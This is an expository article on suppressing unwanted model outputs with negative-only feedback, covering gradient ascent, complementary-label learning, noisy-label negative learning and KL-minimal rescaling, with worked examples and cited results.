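# Suppressing unwanted model outputs using only negative feedback

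## What a negative signal says and what it leaves open

In machine learning, a negative signal is a label or reward that marks an output as unwanted without supplying a wanted one. Developers use such signals to make classifiers and language models less likely to produce errors, toxic text or dangerous advice. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a stronger bathroom cleaner, and the chatbot recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which gives off a toxic gas. A reviewer marks the answer as unacceptable but doesn't write a better one, so the developer has only the prompt, the answer and the mark. Training is negative-only if every signal about the task has this form.

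Such signals are common because noticing a fault is easier than writing a good answer. The reviewer had to recognise one dangerous sentence, whereas writing a replacement would have required knowing which cleaners work. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) argues that user reports and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad outputs) yield harmful examples cheaply, while helpful examples often require hiring people to write them. The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) illustrates the more expensive approach. Annotators attacked several versions of the language model at once, scored the replies, and wrote a safe, helpful and correct answer themselves whenever no reply earned a perfect score. Ordinary users will rarely go to that trouble. According to *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), they tend to write what was wrong, and asking them for a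 corrected answer at every mistake is unnatural.

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) found 101 cases of unprompted user feedback in 223 usable chat logs. Only 9 were positive. Thirteen were bare objections such as "that's incorrect", 18 came with a correction, and the rest were repeated requests or requests for clarification. They attribute the imbalance to the fact that correcting a chatbot helps users get what they want, while thanking it does not. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports a more even split on one deployed chatbot, where 2.6% of messages received a thumbs up and 2.2% a thumbs down. Only 0.1% of messages were disliked as inappropriate. Most everyday dislikes concern nonsense or digression, so a developer who wants to suppress harmful content will probably need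 red teaming as well.

### Probabilities, updates and distances

A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one: p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). For example, three options with logits 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first logit drops to 0 and the other two stay the same, the probabilities become 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The second and third options become more likely even though their logits did not change, because the probabilities must still sum to one.

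The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it. A hundred tokens at 0.9 each give an answer with a probability of about 0.00003. Researchers therefore usually work with the logarithm, the log-likelihood, which turns the product into a sum (here about -10.5). Because any exact answer is so unlikely, deleting one would change almost nothing that a user could notice. Suppression is therefore useful only if its effect spreads to similar answers. Yao and colleagues make that spread one of their explicit goals, but the same spread can also damage answers that nobody objected to.

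Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, in small steps. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and an ordinary step moves the parameters θ the opposite way:

θ_new = θ - η × gradient of the loss,

where η sets the size of the step. With the loss -log p(answer), this makes the answer more likely. Reversing the step makes the answer less likely; this is gradient ascent, the plainest way to use a negative signal. Answers share parameters, so a step aimed at one of them moves the logits of others too, and the probability can end up mostly on outputs that were already likely (the squeezing effect, which *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) links to continued pushes on outputs that are already very rare).

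The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. KL(p‖q) is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all outputs. Suppose the old probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training removes the first option, leaving 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Then KL(new‖old) is log2(2), or 1 bit, while KL(old‖new) is infinite because the first option had a probability of 0.5 and now has a probability of 0. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi, 2024) uses the finite one, KL(new‖old), to define the smallest change that removes a set of outputs. The old probabilities come from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from before the suppression training.

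On-policy training penalizes outputs sampled from the current model, while off-policy training penalizes outputs from a fixed list. The harmful answers in the experiments of Yao and colleagues did not have to come from the model being trained. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi annotated outputs from the original model, so their list matches the model at the start but less well as the model changes. A model can stop producing everything on a fixed list and still produce a close variant that isn't on it. Sampling from the current model may turn up the variant, but this requires judging the new outputs.

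### How much one negative signal conveys

As a rough measure from information theory, an observation that had probability q beforehand provides -log2(q) bits. If an image belongs to one of ten equally likely classes, the true label provides log2(10) = 3.32 bits. The label "not class 3" leaves nine candidates and provides log2(10/9) = 0.15 bits, about 1/22 as much. Nine different exclusions would identify the class and together provide the same 3.32 bits. But exclusions drawn at random can repeat, so it takes about 25 on average to rule out all nine wrong classes. With only two equally likely classes, "not A" means "B", so either label provides one bit. Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017) make the same observation in *Learning from Complementary Labels*, where a complementary label names one class to which an example does not belong.

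A trained model does not assign equal probability to all options, and this can make an objection more informative. If we treat the model's probability p for an answer as its belief that the answer is right, learning that the answer is wrong provides -log2(1 - p) bits. At p = 0.1 this is the 0.15 bits from before. At p = 0.9 it is 3.32 bits, as much as a true label among ten classes provides. An objection to something the model would hardly ever have produced provides almost no information.

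This calculation assumes a single right answer, as in arithmetic. The question about bathroom cleaners has countless acceptable and unacceptable answers, and the reviewer's mark against one gives no information about how the others rank. It also doesn't identify which part of the answer was at fault. If a paragraph advises both opening a window and mixing bleach and ammonia, a mark against the whole answer counts against both pieces of advice. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi avoid this by labelling individual tokens.

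Long answers make the imbalance worse. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* considers reinforcement learning in which a model samples an answer and receives a score at the end. The score supplies a roughly constant number of bits regardless of the answer's length, while ordinary training on text supplies some at every token, so with thousands of tokens per answer the difference is about a thousandfold. If every sample earns the same score, the scores supply no bits. Thinking Machines presents the per-answer figure as an upper bound that may hold only for policy-gradient methods, which raise or lower the probability of a sampled answer in proportion to its score.

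A negative signal can have a large effect even though it carries few bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the puzzle that RL training succeeds at all. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports a phase of training in which each additional negative example could improve accuracy ten times as much as each additional positive one. This is probably because a pretrained model already has most of what it needs. If its second choice is good, removing the first is enough. The bit count limits how much information the label adds, so the quality of the result depends heavily on what the model already ranked next.

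In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much a bare objection helps a model correct an answer. They planted errors in strong answers to hard prompts, for instance by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial condition from a command. They then had a small and a large model improve the faulty answers, with varying amounts of help. The table gives the share of planted errors that each model repaired.

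| What the model learned about the answer | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.2% | 86.3% |
| That a problem exists | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| What the problem is | 65.85% | 92.8% |
| How to fix it | 80.8% | 95.6% |

For both models, the bare objection produced roughly a third of the gain that full instructions did. That is more than one would expect from the bit count, but the setting is favorable. The models revised one answer after reading the objection, with no change to their parameters, and could reread that answer to look for the fault. Gradient ascent has no such step and only lowers the probability of the tokens it is given.

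### A ladder of supervision

Since a negative signal leaves so much open, most methods add something to it. The additions form a rough ladder.

| Supervision | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Negatives alone | Outputs to make less likely | Everything about the other outputs |
| Negatives plus a reference model | The old probabilities, as a measure of how far to move | Whether the old model's next choices were acceptable |
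| Negatives plus a retain set | Examples of behaviour to leave unchanged | What to answer on the prompts that drew the bad outputs |
| Negatives plus a replacement answer | An output to raise in place of the bad one | Whether the replacement suits the prompt |
| Full preference pairs | A judgment that one answer is better than another | Whether the better answer is good enough |

The rungs can combine, and many methods presented as negative-only stand above the lowest one. Yao and colleagues describe their setting as one with only negative samples, but their full update combines gradient ascent on harmful answers, training towards random unrelated answers on the same prompts, and a KL penalty that holds the model near its original behaviour on normal questions. It therefore uses a replacement answer, a retain set and a reference model. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues,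 2024) starts from a method for preference pairs and drops the preferred answer, but it keeps the reference model and adds a retain set for its best results. In *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024), the only human signal is negative, but the model also trains on its own sampled responses as anchors and against reference models. Duan, Yi and colleagues had found a good deal of toxic text among the preferred answers in existing datasets, which gave them a reason to distrust human-preferred answers.

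The most optimistic claim for negative feedback comes from Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, a position paper without experiments. Cheng argues that preferences depend endlessly on context, whereas faults are discrete and checkable, so enough prohibitions will leave only approximately acceptable outputs. Cheng cites the three methods just described as cases where specifying what to avoid was sufficient. But each method specified more than that, so their success is evidence for negative feedback with additions. The argument also moves too quickly from rules to sentences, which are what a training signal applies to. "No instructions for making toxic gas" is one rule, but an unlimited number of sentences could break it. Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to specify through prohibitions.

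Feedback that compares outputs also leaves open where the probability goes, even when the judge is truthful. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) examines models that predict, in words, what will happen after an action such as a robot's push. The models began with accurate probabilities. Training on a truthful judge's comparisons then moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occur in the given situation. Training on the actual outcomes kept the figure at or below 1.4 points.

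### Five destinations for the freed probability

Suppose training succeeds in the narrow sense and the chatbot no longer gives the marked answer about bleach and ammonia. The probability that this answer used to have can go to five places:

- a rephrasing of the same content, such as advice to add ammonia to a chlorine-based cleaner;
- a different unsafe output, such as advice to mix bleach with vinegar, which also releases a toxic gas;
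- a refusal to discuss cleaning products;
- a safe and useful answer, such as advice to use one product at a time with the window open;
- nonsense, such as a row of symbols or a blank reply.

Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi point out that a loss built only from negative examples reaches its minimum once the listed outputs have zero probability, whether the remaining probability is spread over many outputs or concentrated on one.

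Experiments have produced several of these outcomes, sometimes in one run. When Yao and colleagues applied plain gradient ascent to a small model, it still gave harmful answers to the training prompts after about 200 batches, even though the loss on the listed harmful answers had risen above 60. After about 1,000 batches it printed only whitespace. *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) shows one method producing two different results. A question about killing people drew a string of hash signs, while a question about stealing money drew the reply that it was probably illegal. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a harmless example from arithmetic, in which preference training on 11 × 12 raised the probability of another non-preferred answer that had already been likely.

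Which replacement outputs count as success depends on the task. Yao and colleagues argue that a developer with few resources should put stopping harm first, and they accept nonsense as the best output that can be expected from negative examples alone. Accepting nonsense is defensible when the request is to plan a murder, where a refusal would also do. But the person with the dirty bathroom asked a reasonable question, so a refusal fails them, though much less badly than advice that could poison them.

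Counting only the marked outputs can be misleading. Suppose 30 of every 100 answers to a set of prompts are harmful, 20 in wordings that reviewers have listed and 10 in other wordings. Training cuts the listed ones from 20 to 1, a fall of 95%. If 12 of the 19 freed answers become rephrasings, 3 become other unsafe outputs and nothing else shifts, 26 answers in 100 are still harmful, so harm has fallen by only 13%. Assessing a claim that negative feedback has suppressed a behaviour therefore requires knowing how the freed probability divided among the five destinations, and which choices in the signals, the penalty and the added supervision produced that division.

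## Learning a classifier from labels that say only what is wrong

The theory behind negative-only training is strongest for classification. A classifier chooses from a short, fixed list of classes, each example has exactly one right class, and whoever collects the labels can decide which wrong classes to ask about. In 2017, Ishida and colleagues showed that under these conditions a classifier can learn the right classes using only complementary labels, each of which names a class that an example does not belong to.

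Ishida and colleagues propose picking one of the K classes at random and asking a worker whether the image belongs to it. A "yes" provides an ordinary label and a "no" provides a complementary one. Workers can answer this question faster than they can search a long list for the correct class. They also consider private questions, such as those in psychological counselling, where people may be more willing to name one false answer than to give the true one.

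### Recovering the right class from the wrong ones

The mathematics depends on the random choice of class. Take a group of images that look alike, and let p_k be the share of them that belongs to class k. A correct complementary label can name class k only on the other images, which make up 1 - p_k of the group. On each of those, class k is one of K - 1 equally likely wrong classes. The chance q_k that a complementary label names class k is therefore

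q_k = (1 - p_k) / (K - 1), which rearranges to p_k = 1 - (K - 1) q_k.

Suppose there are three classes, and the complementary labels name class 1 in 10% of cases, class 2 in 40% and class 3 in 50%. The class probabilities are then 1 - 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, 1 - 2 × 0.4 = 0.2 and 1 - 2 × 0.5 = 0. Class 1 is the most likely because workers rarely rule it out. This is evidence for class 1 only because the workers had to consider it as often as the other two.

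Under the same formula, any error in q_k becomes K - 1 times larger in p_k. If half the group belongs to class k, estimating that proportion to a given precision takes 2K - 3 times as many complementary labels as ordinary ones, or 17 times as many with ten classes and 197 times as many with a hundred. Sampling error can also make an estimated probability negative. With three classes, if class 3 turned up in 52% of the labels instead of 50%, its estimated probability would be -0.04.

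### An unbiased estimate that can fall below zero

Training a classifier means minimizing its risk, the average loss over all the data it could be given. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability the model gives to the true class. The 2017 method could estimate the risk from complementary labels only if the loss had a particular symmetry, which cross-entropy lacks. Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2019) removed this restriction with a short derivation in *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models*.

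Write loss(k) for the loss that the model would incur on an image if k were its true class. For a group of similar images the risk is Σ_k p_k loss(k). Putting 1 - (K - 1) q_k in place of p_k gives

Σ_k p_k loss(k) = Σ_k loss(k) - (K - 1) Σ_k q_k loss(k).

The last sum is the average loss on the complementary label, so

risk = expectation of [Σ_k loss(k) - (K - 1) loss(complementary label)].

The right-hand side contains no true labels. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many data sets equals the true risk, and the derivation holds for any loss and any model.

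We can check this with the three-class example. Suppose the model gives the classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so its losses are 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30. With true shares of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, its risk is 0.61. In the complementary version, an image marked "not class 1" contributes 3.56, one marked "not class 2" contributes 1.05, and one marked "not class 3" contributes -0.34. Weighting these by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 also gives 0.61.

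The third contribution is negative, even though cross-entropy never is. The loss on the named class enters the sum once with a plus sign and K - 1 times with a minus sign, so its weight is -(K - 2), or -8 with ten classes. Minimizing this term amounts to gradient ascent on the named class's loss. Because cross-entropy has no upper limit, the model can keep lowering the estimate by driving the named class's probability towards zero.

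This strategy fails over the whole population because similar images carry different complementary labels, and the average weight on each class comes to p_k, which cannot be negative. But a training set usually has one complementary label per image, so a flexible network can memorize which class to exclude for each image. The estimated risk then falls below zero while the model learns little about how to choose among the remaining classes.

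Ishida and colleagues observed this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With a linear model, the estimated risk fell below zero after about 100 passes through the data. Test accuracy peaked around the same time and then slowly declined. With a small neural network of 500 hidden units, the estimate turned negative much sooner and accuracy dropped sharply.

Their remedy first rearranges the estimate into K parts, one for each true class. Each part estimates the loss on the images that really belong to that class, so its true value cannot be negative. The non-negative correction sets any part that falls below zero to zero. This makes the estimate slightly biased, and it only stops the overfitting from getting worse, since a part fixed at zero has no gradient. The gradient ascent trick goes further by raising the parts that are too low whenever any part falls below a threshold in a mini-batch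 (the small group of examples behind one update). Because this ascent is on the estimated risk, it partly undoes the ascent on the named classes that caused the problem.

Forward correction, which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2018, converts the model's class probabilities into predicted probabilities for each complementary label and applies ordinary cross-entropy to them, so the loss has no negative term. With uniform labels, the predicted probability of the observed label is (1 - p)/(K - 1), where p is the model's probability for the class the label names and K is the number of classes. The loss is then -log(1 - p) plus a constant.

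The table shows the test accuracies that Ishida and colleagues reported in 2019. They used complementary labels both to train the classifiers and to choose the settings. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, Kuzushiji-MNIST contains cursive Japanese characters, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs. All four data sets have ten classes.

| Data set | 2017 estimator | Forward correction | 2019 estimator with gradient ascent |
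|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 79.3% | 88.7% | 88.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 74.7% | 77.5% | 78.7% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 56.7% | 62.0% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33.4% | 30.8% | 36.8% |

The new estimator clearly beat forward correction only on CIFAR-10, where it still misclassified more than 60% of the images. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (Mai, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments on CIFAR-10 with uniform labels, using a different network and randomly cropped and flipped images. Forward correction reached 65.0% accuracy and the gradient ascent version reached 57.4%. The 2019 ranking on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to have depended on the training set-up.

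Developers normally choose a step size, or when to stop training, by checking accuracy on held-out examples with true labels. If every label is complementary, they can use the unbiased estimate of the risk on held-out examples instead, but an estimate that is right on average can still vary too much to rank two settings reliably. Choosing settings this way raised the accuracy of forward correction on Kuzushiji-MNIST from 62.0% to 65.4% but lowered it on Fashion-MNIST from 77.5% to 73.5%. It also lowered the accuracy of the 2017 method on CIFAR-10 from 33.4% to 25.9%.

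### Labels that are not uniform

Annotators who choose which wrong class to name are unlikely to choose uniformly. Someone labeling photographs of cats may answer "not an airplane" every time, which is true but doesn't help separate cats from dogs. Ishida and colleagues suggest that collectors would have to encourage annotators to make harder exclusions, for instance by paying more for certain classes.

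Researchers describe such preferences with a transition matrix Q, whose entry Q_kj is the chance that an image of true class k receives the complementary label j. The label frequencies are q_j = Σ_k p_k Q_kj. In the uniform case, the diagonal entries are zero and all others are 1/(K - 1). Forward correction also works with other matrices, as long as the developer knows them. Estimating the matrix usually requires some images with true labels, and Mai and colleagues report that two to five per class is common. A method that needs these images no longer uses only negative feedback.

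Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026), in *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, object that neither assumption fits the way people collect these labels, because real annotations are rarely uniform and images with certain true labels may be unavailable. They replace both assumptions with the selected-completely-at-random setting, in which an image can have any number of complementary labels. For each class k, an image outside that class has a constant probability c_k of carrying the label "not k". This probability can differ between classes, but for a given class it must not depend on what the image looks like.

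This turns the problem into K separate yes-or-no problems. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 images are cats and that 300 of the 900 non-cats carry the label "not a cat", so c_k is one third. The 700 unlabelled images then contain the 100 cats and the other 600 non-cats. Since the 300 labelled images are a random sample of non-cats, the developer can estimate the total loss on the cats without any cat labels. The developer scores every image as if it were a cat, adds up the loss on the 700 unlabelled images, and subtracts 600 times the average loss on the labelled ones.

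The subtraction can again produce negative estimates, which Wang and colleagues correct, for instance by taking the absolute value. The method also requires the share of cats in the data. If the developer doesn't know it, existing techniques can estimate it from the labelled and unlabelled groups, provided that, roughly, some images are unmistakably not cats. A more practical weakness is that annotators may answer "not a cat" more readily for trucks than for foxes. The labelled images would then not be a random sample of non-cats, and the subtraction would leave the foxes counted as cats.

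Collecting several complementary labels per image also makes each image more informative, but it requires more questions per image. A collector with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between labeling more images and ruling out more classes for each one.

Imperfectly collected labels can greatly reduce accuracy. Mai and colleagues compared several sets of complementary labels for CIFAR-10, all with forward correction. Simulated labels, which were uniform and free of errors, gave the 65.0% accuracy reported above. Labels from human annotators, who chose among four random classes, gave 39.3%. About 3.9% of the human labels mistakenly named the true class, and their distribution was uneven. Labels from a vision-language model (one that answers questions about images) had an error rate of only 0.24% but still gave just 56.6%, so errors don't fully explain the lower accuracy.

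### The problem of many classes

Complementary labels become much less useful as the number of classes grows. In their 2017 experiments, Ishida and colleagues trained a linear model on 500 digits per class. Accuracy was about 95% with three digits and between 56% and 59% with all ten. On a data set of 25 letters, accuracy with complementary labels alone was 6.5%, compared with 4% for guessing.

Adding a few ordinary labels changed this result considerably. The same experiment on letters had 22 ordinary labels and 528 complementary labels per class. Using the ordinary labels alone gave 11.9% accuracy, and using both kinds gave 31.0%. The yes-or-no procedure provides such a mixture without extra work, since about one question in K receives a "yes", though this is only one in a hundred when there are a hundred classes.

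Mai and colleagues report that methods with uniform labels reach only 5% to 7% on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training photographs in 100 classes. Their proposal, Bias-Induced Constrained Labeling (BICL), makes the labels less uniform on purpose. It has four steps:

1. A pretrained network converts each image into a list of features, and a clustering algorithm sorts the images into as many groups as there are classes.
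2. For each group, the collector draws four class names at random and keeps the same four for every image in the group.
3. A vision-language model picks the name among the four that does not fit the image. The order of the names changes from image to image.
4. The developer estimates the transition matrix from five true labels per class and trains with a method that uses the matrix.

The next table shows the resulting accuracies on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet-200, which has 100,000 training photographs in 200 classes. CPE-F is a related method that estimates the probability of each complementary label. In the last row, the same vision-language model predicted the true class directly, and the classifier trained on those predictions in the ordinary way.

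| Training method and labels | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward correction, uniform labels | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Forward correction, BICL labels | 46.7% | 32.2% |
| CPE-F, uniform labels | 5.1% | 2.1% |
| CPE-F, BICL labels | 46.6% | 31.9% |
| 2019 estimator with gradient ascent, uniform labels | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 2019 estimator with gradient ascent, BICL labels | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary training on direct answers | 36.5% | 16.5% |

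The gains with forward correction are about eightfold on both data sets, consistent with the "more than sevenfold" improvement that Mai and colleagues claim. The 2019 estimator does no better than guessing. This is unsurprising with BICL labels, because the estimator was derived for uniform labels. With uniform labels, the likely cause is the weight on the named class, which is -98 when there are a hundred classes.

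It is less clear that these gains come from learning what the images are not. Because each group of images has its own short list, the named class partly reveals which group the image came from. With a hundred groups and four names per list, a given name appears on about four lists, so "not a lamp" narrows the candidates to roughly four groups. This would be true even if the names had nothing to do with lamps. Mai and colleagues estimate that a BICL label on CIFAR-100 provides 2.07 bits about the true class, whereas a uniform exclusion among a hundred equally likely classes provides log2(100/99), or 0.014 bits. (Their own estimate for the uniform labels is 0.18 bits, probably too high because there are only about five images for each pair of true and named classes.)

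One of their experiments supports this reading. On CIFAR-20, which sorts the CIFAR-100 images into 20 broader classes, they used the true classes to assign the lists, then replaced the vision-language model with a rule that picked at random among four wrong names. Forward correction reached 69.8% with the rule and 68.9% with the model, so the annotator's judgment mattered little once the lists were in place. The practical version has no true classes and relies on clustering to assign the lists. Splitting CIFAR-100 into 150 groups instead of 100 lowered accuracy from 46.7% to 37.0%, although the same change barely lowered accuracy on TinyImageNet-200.

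So BICL is evidence that a designed labelling scheme can make low-effort answers useful with many classes, but it is weaker evidence that exclusions themselves are useful. Its advantage over direct answers may partly reflect the clustering and the 500 true labels that CIFAR-100 required, which the direct answers did not have. A fair test would give both to an ordinary classifier. With only ten classes, direct answers still did better, at 85.1% against 81.2% for BICL.

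Mai, Lin and Nguyen (2026) still assume the older limit, even though two of them also worked on BICL. In *CAVA*, they describe current methods as workable at about 20 classes, and all their experiments stay within that scale.

### Exclusions as protection against wrong labels

Complementary labels also help with a different problem. Large image collections contain wrong labels, and a network that trains on them long enough will memorize the errors. Kim, Yim and colleagues (2019), in *NLNL*, proposed to treat each given label as a source of exclusions. At every training step, their method draws a random class other than the given label and lowers its probability with the loss

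-log(1 - p),

where p is the model's probability for the drawn class. They call this negative learning. Forward correction produces the same loss when complementary labels are uniform, and the unlikelihood loss for language models has the same form.

Exclusions are useful for training because even a wrong label usually yields a correct one. If someone has labelled a dog as a car, "this is a car" is false, but "this is not a bird" is true. With ten classes, the excluded class is drawn at random from the nine other than the given label. If 40% of labels are wrong, an exclusion is false only when the label is wrong and the draw picks the true class, which has a probability of 0.4/9, or about 4.4%.

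This figure overstates the method's safety, because the exclusions repeat. Over many steps, the draws for the mislabelled dog will rule out every class except "car", including "dog". Together they leave only "car", just as the original label did, and a network that fitted all of them perfectly would memorize the error. The protection must therefore come partly from how strongly each image influences the training updates.

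Suppose the network has learned enough from other images to give the true class a probability of 0.9, with the other nine classes sharing the rest equally. Under ordinary training, the mislabelled dog pulls the logit of its given label upward with a strength of 0.99, about ten times the 0.1 of a correctly labelled image. Under negative learning, the average pulls are almost the same, 0.011 and 0.010, so the correct labels can outweigh the errors because there are more of them. Negative learning is slow because both pulls are weak.

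Kim and colleagues dealt with the slow progress by training in three stages. The first applied negative learning to all the images. The second continued it only on images whose given label had a probability above 1/K, because they considered the others more likely to be mislabelled. The third switched to ordinary training on images whose given label had a probability above 0.5. They then treated images below that threshold as mislabelled, discarded their labels, used a network trained on the other images to propose new ones, and trained a final network on all the images.

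On CIFAR-10 with 9% wrong labels, the method flagged 92.9% of the errors, and 85.2% of the images it flagged were mislabeled. With 45% wrong labels, the figures were 95.8% and 95.4%. The errors were random, which makes them easier to handle than systematic confusion between similar classes.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Negative and Positive Learning for Noisy Labels*, traced a remaining weakness to the rare false exclusions, in which the random draw hits the true class of a mislabelled image. The loss pushes hardest against the true class when the network already gives it a high probability. They therefore multiply the loss by 1 - p, which they treat as a constant when computing the gradient. At p = 0.9, this reduces the push against the true class from 0.9 to 0.09. Pushing less against the classes in which the model has most confidence makes sense here, even though the method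 works by lowering probabilities, because the exclusions are random and a confident model is more likely to be right than a random draw that contradicts it.

The 2021 method also trains on positive and negative labels together, so the three stages become one. It uses an image for positive training only if every class other than the favoured one has a probability below 1/K. The favoured class can be the network's own prediction instead of the given label. The change also helped with systematic errors. When Kim and colleagues swapped labels between dogs and cats, the second stage of the 2019 method had almost no effect, because the swapped labels still had probabilities above the threshold. Both papers claimed the best accuracies of their time after an additional relabelling step.

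*CAVA* applies a similar filter in the opposite direction. Its labels are complementary from the start, and a label is wrong if it names the true class. Such an error does more damage than an ordinary false label because it trains the model to suppress the right answer. Mai and colleagues compare each image with a small set of correctly labelled ones, 2,000 in most of their experiments, and flag its label if the image most resembles the class that the label rules out. A flagged label names the true class, so the developer can reuse it as a positive example.

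Whether to reuse flagged labels as true labels depends on how common errors are. Mai and colleagues derive a formula for the share of flagged labels that name the true class. With ten classes, if 4% of the labels are wrong and the comparison picks the wrong class for one image in ten, the share is 77%. If only 1% of the labels are wrong, the share drops to 45%, so most of the reused labels would be false and removing the flagged images would be safer.

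### Why the exclusions have to cover every class

Ishida and colleagues note in their 2019 paper that no learning procedure can work without some assumption about how complementary labels arise. To make learning possible, the developer must know or be able to estimate the chance that each wrong class is given as a complementary label, and different true classes must lead to different patterns of exclusions. In terms of the transition matrix, this means that the matrix must allow only one set of class probabilities to fit the observed label frequencies. For example, if annotators answer "not an airplane" for every cat and every dog, the labels cannot separate cats from dogs, however many are collected.

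The methods above ensure coverage in different ways. In the yes-or-no procedure, every class appears in the questions equally often. In the selected-completely-at-random setting, each class has its own rate, which can be low but not zero. In negative learning for wrong labels, a computer draws the exclusions, so the developer knows their distribution exactly.

Complaints about a language model's outputs lack this coverage, because users can object only to answers they have seen. In the three-class example, the scarcity of objections to class 1 was evidence in its favour because the workers had considered all three classes equally often. If no user has objected to advice to mix bleach with vinegar, the model may simply never have given it. A record of how often each answer appeared would help to interpret a lack of complaints about answers that users saw, but not about answers they never saw.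 Drawing answers uniformly at random would restore coverage in theory, but almost every random string of tokens is gibberish, and the model learns very little when a reviewer rejects gibberish.

Ruling out every wrong answer to an open question would still not leave just one. A developer can still meet the condition by asking about each option in turn when there are only a few, as in a multiple-choice test or a choice among five prepared replies. In free text, complaints leave most possible answers unjudged.

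## What pushing one output down does to all the others

Lowering the probability of one answer changes the probabilities of all the others, including those that nobody has judged. The update rule determines how the freed probability is divided among them. The division that changes the other answers least keeps their probabilities in the same proportions. Gradient ascent instead gives a disproportionate share to answers that were already likely.

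### The smallest change that removes an output

Zhang and colleagues look for the distribution closest to the original, as measured by KL(new‖old), among those that give the unwanted outputs zero probability. The solution multiplies the probability of every other output by the same factor.

To derive this, let r be the total probability that the original model gave to the unwanted outputs. The other outputs have a total probability of 1 - r, so the rescaled probability of an output x is old(x)/(1 - r). Now take any candidate distribution that avoids the unwanted outputs. For every output it can produce, old(x) = (1 - r) × rescaled(x), and therefore

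KL(new‖old) = Σ new(x) log[new(x)/old(x)] = KL(new‖rescaled) - log(1 - r).

The last term is the same for every candidate. The term before it cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the candidate equals the rescaled distribution. The rescaled distribution is therefore the unique closest one, at a distance of -log(1 - r). When the removed output had a probability of 0.01, this distance is only 0.0145 bits.

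A developer could produce the same distribution without training by sampling from the old model and discarding unwanted answers until an acceptable one appears. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the order of removal doesn't matter. Removing the advice about bleach and ammonia before the advice about bleach and vinegar gives the same result as the reverse. Positive examples lack this property, because an example of a good answer doesn't specify how probable that answer should become.

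Rescaling keeps the old model's ranking of everything that remains, including any harmful outputs. Suppose harmful outputs have a total probability of h, and training removes harmful outputs with a total probability of r. The remaining harm is (h - r)/(1 - r), so harm falls by

r(1 - h)/(1 - r).

If training removes outputs with a total probability of r and the rest keep their relative probabilities, every remaining output, including the harmful ones, becomes more likely by a factor of 1/(1 - r). For example, if 30% of answers are harmful and training removes two thirds of them, the harmful share falls to 12.5% rather than 10%. The effect is larger when most answers are harmful. If 90% are harmful and training removes harmful answers with a total probability of 50%, the harmful share falls to 80% rather than 40%.

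Average harm can even increase if outputs differ in severity. If each output has a severity score, with zero for safe ones, removing an output with probability r and score s changes the average score S by r(S - s)/(1 - r). The average therefore rises whenever the removed output was milder than average. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are insults with a severity of 1, 30% are dangerous advice with a severity of 10, and 10% are acceptable. Removing the insults reduces the harmful share from 90% to 75%, but the dangerous share grows from 30% to 75% and the average severity rises from 3.6 to 7.5.

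For text, it also matters whether one rescales whole answers or single tokens. Suppose half of a model's answers begin with "Mix" and half with "Open", and nine in ten of the "Mix" answers are dangerous. If one discards the dangerous answers and rescales the rest, 9% of the remaining answers begin with "Mix". If one rescales at the token where the danger appears, 50% still begin with "Mix", but all of them now continue in a way that only one in ten did before. Both methods remove all the danger, but the first result is 0.86 bits from the original distribution and the second is 1.66 bits. Zhang and colleagues rescale token by token because a model computes a full distribution at every position, whereas nobody can list all possible answers.

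### What one step of gradient ascent does

Gradient ascent has no target distribution. To see what it does instead, consider a single prompt and suppose that each possible answer has its own logit, which training can move separately. The log-probability of answer y is

log p_y = z_y - log Σ_j exp(z_j).

Raising z_y by a small amount increases this by 1 - p_y per unit, and raising any other logit z_j decreases it by p_j per unit. A step of gradient ascent on the loss for y moves the logits in the direction that lowers log p_y:

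- the logit of y changes by -η(1 - p_y);
- the logit of every other answer j changes by +η p_j.

All the other logits rise, and those of likely answers rise most. After the softmax, the new probability of each unmarked answer is proportional to p_j exp(η p_j). The ratio of the probabilities of two unmarked answers i and j is therefore multiplied by exp(η(p_i - p_j)), whereas rescaling would leave it unchanged. Each step makes the more likely answer even more likely relative to the other, whether or not the more likely answer is safe.

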